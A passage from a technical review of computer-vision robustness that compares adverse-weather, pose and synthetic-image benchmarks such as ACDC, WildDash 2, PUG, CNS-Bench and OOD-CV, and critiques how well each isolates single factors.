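Loosely matched pairs are still useful for training. The MGCDA method used them to adapt a Cityscapes model to ACDC without ACDC labels, which raised its mIoU from 43.7% to 48.7%. Training the same kind of network with those labels gave 65.3%.

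### One railway in four seasons

In 2012 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK filmed the 729-kilometre railway from Trondheim to Bodø from the front of a train, once in each season. *Single-View Place Recognition under Seasonal Changes* (2018) describes the videos, each about ten hours long, and takes 28,865 pictures per season from them after repairing the GPS data and removing tunnels and stations. Researchers call the dataset Nordland. *What you see is what you get* (2023) considers it ideal for isolating seasonal change, because the rails fix the viewpoint and the videos are exactly synchronised.

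The viewpoint is much better controlled than in ACDC, but snow, leaves and light all change together with the season. *Training a Convolutional Neural Network for Appearance-Invariant Place Recognition* (2015) points out that the weather also varies along such a long route. Winter pictures may therefore show falling snow in one valley and only snow on the ground in the next.

Researchers mostly use Nordland for *place recognition*, in which a program might get a winter picture and have to find the summer picture of the same place. In *CALC2.0* (2019), which matched winter to spring, NetVLAD, an established method, made some wrong matches at every confidence threshold. An older method that uses only greyscale pictures found more correct matches than its colour successor, possibly because snow changes a greyscale picture less. In the summer-to-winter comparison in *LVLM-empowered Multi-modal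 Representation Learning for Visual Place Recognition* (2024), the two best methods both used DINOv2.

Oxford RobotCar, another repeated-route dataset, contains more than 100 drives through Oxford at different times of day and in different seasons, according to *Improving Visual Place Recognition with Sequence-Matching Receptiveness Prediction* (2025). A researcher can compare two drives in similar weather to see how much a model's output changes because of traffic and alignment alone, which isn't possible with Nordland because it has only one drive per condition.

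### Night is still the hardest condition on ACDC

The table compares results on ACDC from 2021 and 2025. HRNet, a convolutional network, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes itself. Rein and SET adapt a foundation model, here the large version of DINOv2, to segmentation. Their scores come from *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025).

| Model | Labelled training pictures | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
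| HRNet, 2021 | Cityscapes | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| HRNet, 2021 | ACDC, all conditions | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2 with Rein, 2025 | Cityscapes | 79.5% | 55.9% | 72.5% | 70.6% |
| DINOv2 with SET, 2025 | Cityscapes | 80.1% | 57.3% | 74.8% | 73.7% |

The DINOv2 models, trained without any labelled pictures of bad weather, did better in fog than an HRNet trained on ACDC, but at night they were at least eight points behind it. These comparisons are approximate because the 2025 scores may come from a different part of ACDC than the 2021 scores, but the differences between conditions are large.

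In late 2026, *ICM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported the same weakness in existing methods, which tended to miss snow-covered pavements and to confuse sky, vegetation and buildings on dark nights, even with a DINOv3 backbone. Its own method adapts a DINOv3 model to ACDC using labelled Cityscapes pictures and unlabelled ACDC ones. During training, it copies patches that the model recognises confidently, such as a clear stretch of pavement, over uncertain patches of the same class in the same picture, and trains the model to give the same answer as before. This raised the best mIoU for this kind of adaptation by 1.9 points to 75.7%.

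*LiDSeg* (2026), which presents a more efficient network, reports its lowest scores at night (54.9 to 56.0%) and its highest in fog. It attributes the difference to physics, because fog, rain and snow weaken and scatter light in much the same way in all colour channels, so a network can correct for them with a simple adjustment. *CoPT* (2025) adds that fog changes the look of a class fairly evenly, whereas lamps at night light up some parts of an object and hide others. *LiDSeg* also credits its pretraining on Foggy Cityscapes, a version of Cityscapes with simulated fog. That may have helped, but the DINOv2 models in the table also did best in fog, even though the only labelled pictures they were trained on showed clear weather.

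Part of the gap between night and the other conditions comes from the mix of objects in the pictures. Sakaridis and colleagues trained the network DeepLabv3+ separately for each condition, and it scored 68.7% in fog and 59.2% at night. Its IoU for trucks was 69.3% in fog but only 8.3% at night, and its IoU for terrain, such as grass verges, was 74.6% in fog and 30.3% at night. Leaving out these two classes would shrink the gap from 9.5 points to about 4. When the network trained on all conditions together, its night score for trucks rose to 24.7%, and such an unstable score suggests that the night pictures contain few trucks.

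A condition's difficulty also depends on the dataset. Night is harder than fog in ACDC, but *FisherTune* (2025) reports the reverse on other datasets for a DINOv2 model fine-tuned on Cityscapes. The model scored 50.4% on Foggy Zurich and 55.3% on Foggy Driving, compared with 62.7% on the night pictures of Dark Zurich. Thicker fog, different objects and different labelling could all contribute to the difference.

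### Lost information and unfamiliar appearance

Fog can cause mistakes in two ways. It makes familiar things look different, which a model can learn to handle, and it hides things completely, which no amount of training can undo. The standard formula for fog shows how both happen in the same picture:

observed colour = t × true colour + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. Suppose β is 0.03 per metre and a pedestrian's coat is 100 brightness levels darker than the wall just behind it. At 20 metres, t is 0.55 and the difference shrinks to 55 levels, so the pedestrian looks pale but is easy to see. At 100 metres, t is 0.05 and the difference is only 5 levels, which camera noise can easily hide.

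ACDC's invalid pixels make it possible to estimate how much each effect contributes. The table gives the mIoU of DeepLabv3+ after training on different pictures. In the last row, the invalid pixels count as correct answers.

| Training pictures | Tested in fog | At night | In rain | In snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| ACDC fog | 68.7% | 40.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
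| ACDC night | 58.5% | 59.2% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| ACDC rain | 65.2% | 46.0% | 73.5% | 63.5% |
| ACDC snow | 59.2% | 38.0% | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| Same condition, invalid pixels excused | 73.1% | 67.1% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

Training on fog raised the fog score by 23.0 points, while excusing the invalid pixels added 4.4. Unfamiliar appearance was therefore a much bigger problem for this network than lost information. The lost information was mainly about small and distant objects, as the formula predicts. Excusing the invalid pixels raised the fog score for people from 53.5% to 63.2% and for bicycles from 40.1% to 53.3%, but the score for roads by only 0.1 points. At night, excusing them added 7.9 points, and the largest gains included sky and vegetation, which are often black.

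However, most of the unfamiliar appearance was not specific to fog. Training on ACDC's rain pictures, without any ACDC fog pictures, raised the fog score to 65.2%, which is 19.5 of the 23.0 points. Rain and fog share grey skies and low contrast, but the network also learned about ACDC's camera and Swiss roads from the rain pictures. The drop from Cityscapes to ACDC fog therefore overstates the effect of fog. Sakaridis and colleagues also labelled 1,503 of the normal pictures. Training on those and testing on fog would remove much of the effect of camera and place.

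The excused pixels are only a rough measure of lost information. Segmentation scores normally ignore pixels without a label, so the parts of a picture that nobody could identify don't count. A model can also guess an invalid pixel correctly from its surroundings, for example that the dark area under a car is road. The 2025 scores of about 80% in fog are higher than the 73.1% that DeepLabv3+ reached even with its invalid pixels excused, so much of its error probably came from the network itself.

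Snow can hide the kerb between road and pavement even in a sharp photograph. Of the four networks each trained on a single condition, the one trained on snow had the lowest scores for both road and pavement.

### WildDash 2 separates weather into hazards

Snow can affect a driving picture through flakes in the air, snow on the road and meltwater on the windscreen. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022) treat these as separate hazards in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. They searched public dashcam videos for difficult conditions in more than 150 countries, and their dataset, WildDash 2, contains 5,032 scenes from those videos. They rated the severity of ten hazards in each scene as none, low or high. The approach goes back to a risk analysis by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues in *WildDash*, the first version of the dataset.

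The score is *panoptic quality*, which also requires the model to distinguish individual cars and people. The table gives the relative drop in this score for the four hazards most closely related to weather and darkness. The first model was trained on Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide set of mostly clear daytime street pictures. The second is the same model after further training on a mixture of Vistas and WildDash 2.

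| Hazard | Scenes with high severity | Drop, Vistas only | Drop, with WildDash 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road covered, for example by snow or leaves | 10.6% | 46.6% | 21.0% |
| Particles in the air: heavy rain, snow, fog | 1.9% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Windscreen: raindrops, wipers, reflections | 4.1% | 28.7% | 26.3% |
| Underexposure | 6.7% | 28.4% | 11.0% |

Further training halved the drop for snow-covered roads but barely changed the drop for blocked windscreens, probably because a model can learn the unfamiliar look of a snowy road but can't recover information that a wiper hides.

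The public leaderboard of WildDash calculates the drop, or impact, as

impact = min(low, high) / max(none, low) − 1

where each word stands for the model's score on scenes of that severity. The formula picks the worse of two scores and divides it by the better of two, so chance differences tend to look like an effect. For example, if a model scores 40% on scenes without blur, 42% with a little and 40% with a lot, the impact is −4.8%, although heavy blur made no difference.

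Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the groups of scenes differ by more than chance. The differences for all four hazards in the table were clearly significant for the Vistas model, but the difference for particles was not quite significant for the retrained model (p = 0.06). Of the benchmark's 776 pictures, 144 are deliberately unsuitable, such as paintings, so at 1.9% only about twelve driving scenes would have a high severity of particles. Three models on the leaderboard have impacts of −22%, −42% and −29% for this hazard, but with so few scenes the differences between them mean little.

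The WildDash 2 leaderboard describes an impact of −10% as the expected loss compared with a similar picture without the hazard. That would be true of paired photographs, but these scenes come from different places. Snow-covered roads, for example, are in cold countries, which may also have different signs and vehicles. WildDash 2 covers far more of the world than ACDC and separates the effects of weather more finely, but it has no matching photographs of the same places without the hazard, which could rule out such confounds.

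### Whether simulated weather predicts real weather

Adding fog to a clear picture with software produces two pictures that share the same traffic, leaves and viewpoint. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores on such pictures predict scores in real weather. They measured the mIoU of segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, both on ACDC and on Cityscapes pictures with 15 kinds of medium-strength digital damage, including snow, frost and fog.

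A model's average score over the 15 kinds had a correlation of 0.76 with its score on ACDC. Scores in simulated and real snow had a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation was only 0.35 between simulated and real fog, and 0.27 between altered brightness and real night. Scores in simulated frost predicted scores in real fog better than those in simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. Squaring the correlations shows that scores in simulated snow account for about 75% of the variation between models in real snow, while scores in simulated fog account for about 12% of the variation in real fog.

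The evidence is too weak, particularly for fog and night, to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that simulated conditions are a reliable proxy and researchers do not need to photograph real ones. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the brightness setting makes pictures lighter, not darker. Even the high correlations may partly reflect differences in the models' overall quality, which measuring effective robustness would correct for. Correlations also describe only how the models rank, so they cannot show whether simulated snow lowers a model's score as much as real snow does. For a stricter test, researchers could add simulated fog to ACDC's normal pictures and compare each result with the real foggy picture of the same street.

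How fog is simulated probably matters. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts two kinds of simulated fog. General corruption benchmarks use an image filter designed to stress models, while fog in driving simulations depends on the distance and shape of the scene. Even distance-based fog did little to help training in 2021. SFSU, a model trained on Foggy Cityscapes, scored 45.6% on ACDC's real fog, while RefineNet, trained on ordinary Cityscapes, scored 46.4%. CMAda, which also used real pictures from Foggy Zurich, reached 51.2%.

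A simple fog formula leaves out camera noise. *SynFog* (2024) trained a network to remove simulated fog, once with and once without simulated sensor noise, and then ran an object detector on real foggy pictures that the network had cleaned. Including the noise raised mean average precision from 69.5% to 71.5% on Foggy Zurich and from 54.7% to 55.5% on a second dataset. The gains are small but make sense, because noise determines how much of a faint, distant object remains visible.

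Simulated weather that looks realistic does not necessarily predict how models perform in real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow until measures of the pictures' appearance fall within the range found in real bad-weather photographs. It notes that this does not test whether the same models perform best in real weather. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, simulated snow looked quite different from real snow to the human eye, but it predicted the models' performance better than any other simulated condition that they compared with its real counterpart.

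## Rendered and generated images as a check on photographs

A weather filter can add fog to a photograph of a car but cannot show the car from below, so researchers who want to change an object's pose, size or surroundings freely have to make the whole picture by computer. Rendering software starts from a 3D model and calculates what a camera would record, while an image generator produces a picture from a written description. Both can remake a picture with one setting changed by any amount. If a recognition model identifies a rendered car at every angle except upside down, the rotation must have caused the failure, because the software changed nothing else.

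### Seven million renders

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, rendered about 7 million pictures of objects from 54 classes, using fifty 3D models per class. They varied the pose, size, position in the frame, lighting colour and background. Each factor had a standard value, such as an upright pose. When they varied only one factor, they used 101 evenly spaced values, or 25 different pictures for the background.

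The researchers trained eleven pretrained models only on renders with standard values, then tested them on other objects from the same classes. The table's first two columns show averages over the eleven models, and the last column shows results for CLIP without training on the renders.

| | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with standard values | 72.3% | 82.7% | 30.1% |
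| Drop when pose varies | 42.0 points | 50.0 points | 14.1 points |
| Drop when background varies | 26.2 points | 22.1 points | 6.5 points |
| Drop when size varies | 22.7 points | 20.2 points | 11.7 points |
| Drop when position varies | 5.8 points | 6.4 points | not reported |
| Drop when lighting colour varies | 2.1 points | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues found that fine-tuned models recognised slightly more objects than linear-probed models in varied poses (33% against 30%) and many more on varied backgrounds (61% against 46%). They conclude that fine-tuning makes models less robust than linear probing, but the fine-tuned models' score fell more when pose varied mainly because it started higher.

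Part of the pose drop probably comes from training on a single pose. Varying the pose cut CLIP's odds of a correct answer to 44% of their original value in the zero-shot test, but to 16% after linear probing on upright objects. The exact size of the drops is also uncertain. Nearly all the accuracies for standard pictures in the appendix are multiples of 1/54, which suggests that the test had only one such picture per class. Each starting accuracy would then have a margin of error of about 12 points. An error in the starting accuracy shifts the drops for all five factors equally, so the order of the factors is more reliable than the size of each drop.

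Fine-tuning on more varied poses helped only the classes shown in those poses. When half of the classes appeared in many poses, models did about 60 points worse on the other half. They apparently learned how specific kinds of objects, such as chairs, look from different sides rather than how rotation changes the appearance of objects in general.

### People and models on rotated objects

A model's errors on rotated objects are more worrying if people find the same pictures easy. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on renders of 3D objects from 51 ImageNet classes. The renders had no background, so only the object itself could reveal the answer.

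The researchers made one upright picture of each object and 180 at random rotations, then ran EfficientNet on them. They kept 51 rotated pictures that EfficientNet labelled correctly and 45 that it got wrong. For each picture, 24 people and 12 other models chose between the right name and a wrong one, usually taken from EfficientNet's top guesses. Chance accuracy was 50%.

| | Upright | Rotated |
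|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The networks scored between 91% and 100% on rendered objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the renders does not explain their errors. The selection of pictures exaggerates the errors somewhat, because EfficientNet's failures make up 47% of the rotated pictures in the test but only about 14.5% of random poses. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the pictures that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on the others. Weighting the two groups by how often they occur among random poses gives an average of about 76%, still far below the human score.

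People who saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds scored about as low as the networks, but they made different mistakes. For example, all the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, while most people got it right. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on details, such as the stretcher's thin legs. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on examples, not on an experiment that changed structure and detail separately.

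Gemini's score shows that a model of 2024 could already match people on this task, but the reason is unclear. Gemini could compare the picture with the two suggested names, as people could, but so could the weaker Claude models. Its training data may also have been different. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve vision-language models detected whether an object had turned with an average accuracy of 87.8%, but judged the size of the turn far less accurately than people did. That benchmark tests a related skill, not recognition, and a model can recognise a chair from every side without being able to estimate angles.

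### Why benchmarks disagree about pose

Pose is one of the easiest factors in ImageNet-X. In the first version of OOD-CV, it lowered a ResNet-50's score by 11 points, and in the renders of Ibrahim and colleagues, it lowered models' scores by 42 points on average. These results can all hold because the three tests contain different poses.

ImageNet-X contains mostly the everyday poses that photographers choose. OOD-CV has more unusual poses, but only those that somebody had photographed and put online. Rendering software covers rotations evenly, including views that almost nobody would photograph, such as the underside of a sofa.

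Suppose a model recognises 90% of objects from common angles and 30% from all others. It scores 87% on a benchmark where 95% of the pictures show common angles, 60% where half do, and 36% where a tenth do. The same model could therefore look robust on one benchmark and fragile on another.

The direction of rotation also matters. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) rendered objects from 151 ImageNet classes with a video-game engine, changing one factor at a time. The table shows how often models recognised the rotated objects.

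| Model | Turned about the vertical axis | Tipped forwards or backwards | Tipped sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.0% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
| Swin | 56.9% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | 47.5% | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| CLIP, large | 51.8% | 29.0% | 26.4% |

Every model did much better on turned objects than on tipped ones. This fits the explanation that models do better on poses that are common in ordinary photographs, because people often photograph a car from different directions but seldom see one lying on its side. Pose therefore has a mild effect in everyday pictures but a severe one over the full range of rotations.

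The gap between the benchmarks is wider because Ibrahim and colleagues trained on one pose, while OOD-CV's training set still contains many. Researchers could separate the two explanations by rendering the same objects at the angles OOD-CV's annotators recorded and at evenly spaced angles, then testing the same models on both sets of images.

Rotating the training photographs cannot supply the missing views of an object, because a flat photograph does not contain the object's hidden side. According to Ollikka and colleagues, earlier tests found that such rotation helps when a test picture is rotated within its own plane, but not when the object turns in depth. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, add that collecting enough real pictures of unusual poses would be very difficult at the scale of current training sets.

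### Snow and fog on a slider

Rendering needs a 3D model for every class, and convincing snow is hard to render. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues therefore used the image generator Stable Diffusion for *CNS-Bench*. Stable Diffusion is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture matching the text prompt appears. Adding "in heavy snow" to a prompt for a jeep may produce a quite different jeep, and the wording doesn't precisely control the amount of snow.

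The researchers solved this with *sliders*. A slider is a small set of changes to the generator's weights, trained to move its output from the plain class towards the same class in snow:

θ* = θ + s · Δ

θ stands for the original weights, Δ for the learned changes and s for their strength. At s = 0 the generator draws the original jeep, and higher values add more snow. To keep the jeep the same, the researchers start from the same random noise each time. They also leave the slider off for the first quarter of the steps, when the generator sets the picture's layout.

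They trained a separate slider for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, 1,400 in all. Six of the changes are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms. The other eight are styles, such as cartoon, plush toy and tattoo.

A strong slider can make an object, such as a saxophone, unrecognisable to anyone. Penalising a model for misclassifying such a picture would be unfair, so the researchers built a filter with four checks. Two use CLIP to measure how well the picture matches the class name, with and without the added condition. The other two use CLIP and DINOv2 to measure how far the picture's features have moved from those of the unchanged version. The filter discards any picture that fails at least two checks.

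On a set of hand-labelled pictures, the filter removed 88% of the spoiled ones and 12% of the good ones. An older method that relied only on CLIP's match with the text removed 90% of the spoiled pictures, but also 36% of the good ones. The good pictures it removed tended to be difficult, so losing them made classifiers look more robust than they were. In a random sample of 300 pictures from the finished benchmark, people judged only three to be spoiled.

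The filter may still favour some models. It kept 192,168 of 420,000 generated pictures, and it is less likely to keep a picture that greatly changes the features of CLIP or DINOv2. Both models are also among the more than 40 that the researchers tested. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 14 changes.

| Model | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
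| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP, large | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| DINOv2, large | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

ConvNeXt is six points ahead of CLIP on unchanged pictures, level with it at a strength of 2 and three points behind at 2.5. The order can also change within a single condition, such as painting style, where a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other designs at low strength but more at high strength. A benchmark with only one strength would not have shown these changes.

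Sliders also show the *failure point*, the lowest strength at which a model gets a picture wrong. Failures build up gradually as snow increases, but with cartoon style many occur suddenly at a strength of about 1.5, perhaps because models switch to predicting "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

Which network design does better depends on the measure, as it does with photographs. DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training method, had a smaller relative error than ConvNeXt, but ConvNeXt did better after the researchers corrected for accuracy on unchanged pictures.

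### Generated weather against real weather

Dünkel and colleagues also used sliders to examine OOD-CV's weather photographs. They generated images of the benchmark's ten classes in snow, rain and fog, and trained a ResNet-50 on its training set. The network scored about 95% on the generated images up to a slider strength of 1.5. Its accuracy fell from a strength of 2 onwards, most steeply in fog, but always stayed above the 68.4% it scored on the 500 real photographs. The researchers could identify only 24 of those photographs as fog.

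They hypothesize that the photographs cause the difference. Some show only part of the object or have something in front of it, and image size, noise and quality also vary. One of the researchers, Adam Kortylewski, helped to build OOD-CV, so he is partly criticizing his own work. The flaws are visible in the printed examples, but the researchers did not measure how many photographs have them or how much each flaw lowers accuracy.

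The generated weather may instead be too mild. People could clearly see the intended change in 24% of pictures from the main *CNS-Bench* set at a strength of 1, 49% at 1.5 and 84% at 2.5. A steady score up to 1.5 is unsurprising if about half of the pictures at that strength show no obvious snow or fog. This evidence is indirect, because the sliders for the OOD-CV classes acted over more of the generation steps and may have had a stronger effect. CLIP also identified the type of weather in nearly all generated pictures, but gave uncertain results for a quarter of the real ones.

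The generated pictures may also be too easy to recognise. The filter removes pictures where the object is hard to see, but real fog often hides part of a car. A score of 95% is high even for clear weather, about ten points above what a ResNet-50 achieved on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs in 2022. If the new network performed similarly on those photographs, about 10 of the 27 points between generated and real weather would be due to generated objects being easier to recognise, rather than to weather or flaws peculiar to the weather photographs.

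Generated pictures capture some real changes. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet and *CNS-Bench* pictures raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%. But ImageNet-R contains paintings and toys, so the gain is evidence only that the generated styles are realistic, not the generated weather.

The photographs very probably contain confounds, but the 27-point gap cannot measure them. For a fairer comparison, the researchers could have people rate how heavy the weather looks in both sets, then match pictures with equal ratings. They could then crop and blur the generated pictures to resemble the photographs and see how much of the remaining gap disappears.

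### Designed experiments

Changing one factor at a time, as in *PUG*'s ImageNet set, makes results easy to interpret. But it cannot show whether two factors amplify each other, and each picture provides information about only one factor. A *full factorial design* solves both problems by combining every value of each factor with every value of the others. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) combines 8 shapes, 12 hues and 10 surface patterns, and renders each combination under 24 conditions. Every hue appears equally often with every shape, so a model cannot use colour as a clue to shape. This design requires 23,040 pictures for a very simple world.

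*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes a *fractional factorial design*, which uses a balanced selection of the possible combinations of factor values. Five factors with two values each have 32 combinations, and the design uses eight of them. The table applies it to factors like those in OOD-CV, with "odd" for an unusual value and a dash for an ordinary one.

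| Picture | Pose | Weather | Context | Texture | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | odd | odd |
| 2 | odd | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | – | odd | – | – | odd |
| 4 | odd | odd | – | odd | – |
| 5 | – | – | odd | odd | – |
| 6 | odd | – | odd | – | odd |
| 7 | – | odd | odd | – | – |
| 8 | odd | odd | odd | odd | odd |

Each factor is odd in four pictures and ordinary in the other four, and within each group of four, each of the other factors is odd in two. All eight pictures therefore contribute to the estimate for every factor. A researcher who changed one factor at a time would need 24 pictures to get equally precise estimates, four of the ordinary condition and four for each of the five changes.

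This saving can make an interaction between two factors look like the effect of a third. In this design, texture is odd exactly when pose and weather are both odd or both ordinary. If an odd pose in bad weather is harder than the two separate effects predict, the extra difficulty will look like an effect of texture. This matters in practice because OOD-CV's classification results suggest that pose and weather strongly amplify each other's effects. Sarkar states that the design keeps the effects of single factors separate from such interactions, but with five factors that takes at least 16 pictures.

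Sarkar did not actually run the eight-picture version. He used 5,000 balanced pictures of simple shapes in one experiment and 400 balanced scenes in another. For each factor he computed

F = variation in the model's loss between values of the factor / variation within them

where the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. A large F means that the factor strongly affects performance. In the first experiment, the training pictures showed only 5 of 40 orientations and linked each shape to a horizontal position. Both problems showed up in the test, with an F of 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for position.

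Training on extra pictures chosen to fix these problems raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, but the same number of pictures drawn at random from all combinations raised it to 82.4%, and another form of broad sampling raised it to 85.1%. Sarkar treats these two sampling methods as ideal references because they require access to the whole range of conditions, though anyone with a fully controllable generator has that access. The diagnosis is useful for explaining failures, but its advantage for choosing training data is unproven.

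F has the same weakness as the error ratio when a model improves. After the correction in the second experiment, segmentation was almost perfect, with an mIoU of 0.998, yet F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar thinks the model shifted its reliance from one factor to another. It is also possible that the variation within groups became so small that a tiny difference between camera angles produced a huge ratio.

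When many factors vary continuously, researchers can instead sample across their full ranges. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) varied nine properties of the camera, lighting and background together and rendered 5,000 pictures of each object. They then fitted an equation to predict how far a model's score for the correct class exceeds its highest score for any other class. Camera distance and elevation were among the three most important factors for all 20 models they tested. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, two convolutional networks with equal accuracy, reacted differently to background saturation and light strength.

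### Range, realism and frequency

How much a factor matters in a synthetic test depends on the range the researcher chooses. In the test by Ibrahim and colleagues, changing the colour of the lighting lowered accuracy by about two points. In *PUG*, lighting was the hardest factor for every model, with an accuracy of 13.6% for ResNet-50 and 6.1% for DINOv2. The engine varied the strength of the light, and the extreme settings may have left little visible. In *MAPS*, distance mattered most, but the camera's farthest position was eight times as far away as its nearest. A narrower range would have made distance look less important.

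Synthetic images can also be out of distribution simply because they are synthetic. CLIP recognised only 30% of the upright objects in Ibrahim and colleagues' renders, so something other than pose made them difficult. The main results table in *PUG* gives no accuracy for unchanged renders, so a model's low score there could be due to the rotation or to the game-engine graphics.

Generators add a further problem, because changing one property may change others. Stable Diffusion learned from web pictures, in which snow often appears with particular landscapes and lighting, and Dünkel and colleagues accept that some failures may be caused by such accompanying changes. Sarkar tested a generator in which changing the drawing style also changed the object's size. F for style was 7.1, compared with 2.4 in a version of the same generator without this side effect. Detecting the side effect required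 that comparison, and nobody has a version of Stable Diffusion without side effects to compare against.

Finally, a synthetic test cannot show how often each condition occurs. To estimate how many mistakes a car's vision system will make in a year, a manufacturer needs the system's error rate at each density of fog, which synthetic images can help measure. It also needs to know how often cars meet fog of that density, and only records from real roads can show this.

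## How cleanly photographs isolate one factor

OOD-CV is a good test of how well photographs can isolate a factor, because Zhao and colleagues published two collections covering the same five factors. If each group of pictures measures only shape, pose, texture, context or weather, a model should show roughly the same weaknesses on both collections, but ResNet-50 showed quite different ones.

### Two versions, two orders

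The table compares ResNet-50's accuracy in the two versions. Rank 1 is the hardest factor.

| Factor | 2022 score | Rank | Version 2 score | Rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 69.2% | 1 | 71.5% | 4 | +2.3 points |
| Shape | 73.2% | 2 | 68.7% | 3 | −4.5 points |
| Pose | 73.8% | 3 | 76.1% | 5 | +2.3 points |
| Texture | 76.2% | 4 | 67.6% | 2 | −8.6 points |
| Context | 78.7% | 5 | 65.1% | 1 | −13.6 points |

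Context went from the easiest factor to the hardest, while accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed (85.2% in 2022 and 83.9% in version 2). Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of factors and d is the difference between a factor's two ranks. The differences are 3, 1, 2, 2 and 4, so Σd² is 34 and ρ is −0.7. Five factors can be arranged in 120 orders, and 14 of those have a ρ of −0.7 or lower with the 2022 order. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the order reversed, and it does not suggest that the order is stable.

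The effect of AugMix also changed. In Zhao and colleagues' 2022 results, training with it raised ResNet-50's score on unusual textures by 5.9 points, but in version 2 it lowered the score by 0.5 points.

The text of version 2 can mislead on these points because some sentences still contain the 2022 figures. Zhao and colleagues write in a table caption that weather affects classifiers most, but context pictures have a lower score in the table. Their discussion of combined factors starts from an accuracy of 85.2%, also the 2022 figure. They give the drop from occlusion as 15.4 points, but the scores in the table differ by 25.4. The scores here come from the tables of the 2023 preprint. Zhao and colleagues published the work in a journal in December 2024. The general conclusions in its abstract are much the same, and none of them depends on which factor has the largest effect.

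Chance in the choice of pictures cannot explain the largest changes. With groups of this size, the difference between two scores has a 95% margin of error of 4 to 4.5 points. The changes for context and texture are far outside that margin, and the change for shape is just outside it. The changes for weather and pose are within it, so they may be due to chance.

There are several possible causes. The added Baidu searches may have found different kinds of scenes. Zhao and colleagues also kept searching for more pictures of classes that had fewer than average, which could have made them more willing to accept borderline cases, or brought in stranger ones. They judged by eye what counted as unusual, and a person's standard can drift over hundreds of hours. If all the 2022 context pictures stayed in the set and ResNet-50 still labelled 78.7% of them correctly, it must have scored only about 60%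 on the added ones. This estimate is rough because some of the old pictures evidently left their groups. Version 2 has 29 context pictures of dining tables, down from 59 in the 2022 version, and 118 texture pictures of trains, down from 130.

The training also changed. In 2022 the network learned from batches of 64 pictures with a starting learning rate (which scales each adjustment to its weights) of 0.0001, while version 2 used batches of 256 and a rate of 0.03. A higher rate can overwrite more of what a network learned from ImageNet, which might matter much more on strange pictures than on ordinary ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training ResNet-50 with each version's settings and testing both networks on each set of photographs. If the order of the factors changed with the photographs but not with the training settings, the settings would be ruled out as the explanation.

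Scores can fall even when researchers try to copy the original collection method exactly. *Landmark Recognition Beyond Curated Benchmarks* reports that Recht and colleagues found drops of 11 to 14 points when they tested ImageNet classifiers on faithfully rebuilt test sets. Re-collection alone can therefore cause a drop about as large as the one for context in OOD-CV, even when no one intends to make the pictures harder.

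The order of difficulty also depends on the model. In the *NOVUM* experiments, context was the hardest factor for ResNet-50, at 45.1%, but weather was the hardest for Swin-T, ConvNeXt and NOVUM. Pose was the easiest for all three standard networks, as in version 2, whereas NOVUM did best on texture, at 90.1%. The most repeatable result here is that pose is the mildest of the five factors for ordinary classifiers, though only for the kinds of poses in OOD-CV.

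### Separating the factor from the class mix

A score can also change because a group contains more pictures of difficult classes. If researchers know the accuracy for each class, they can split the gap between an ordinary test set and a factor group into two parts:

A₁ − A₀ = Σ w₁(a₁ − a₀) + Σ (w₁ − w₀)a₀

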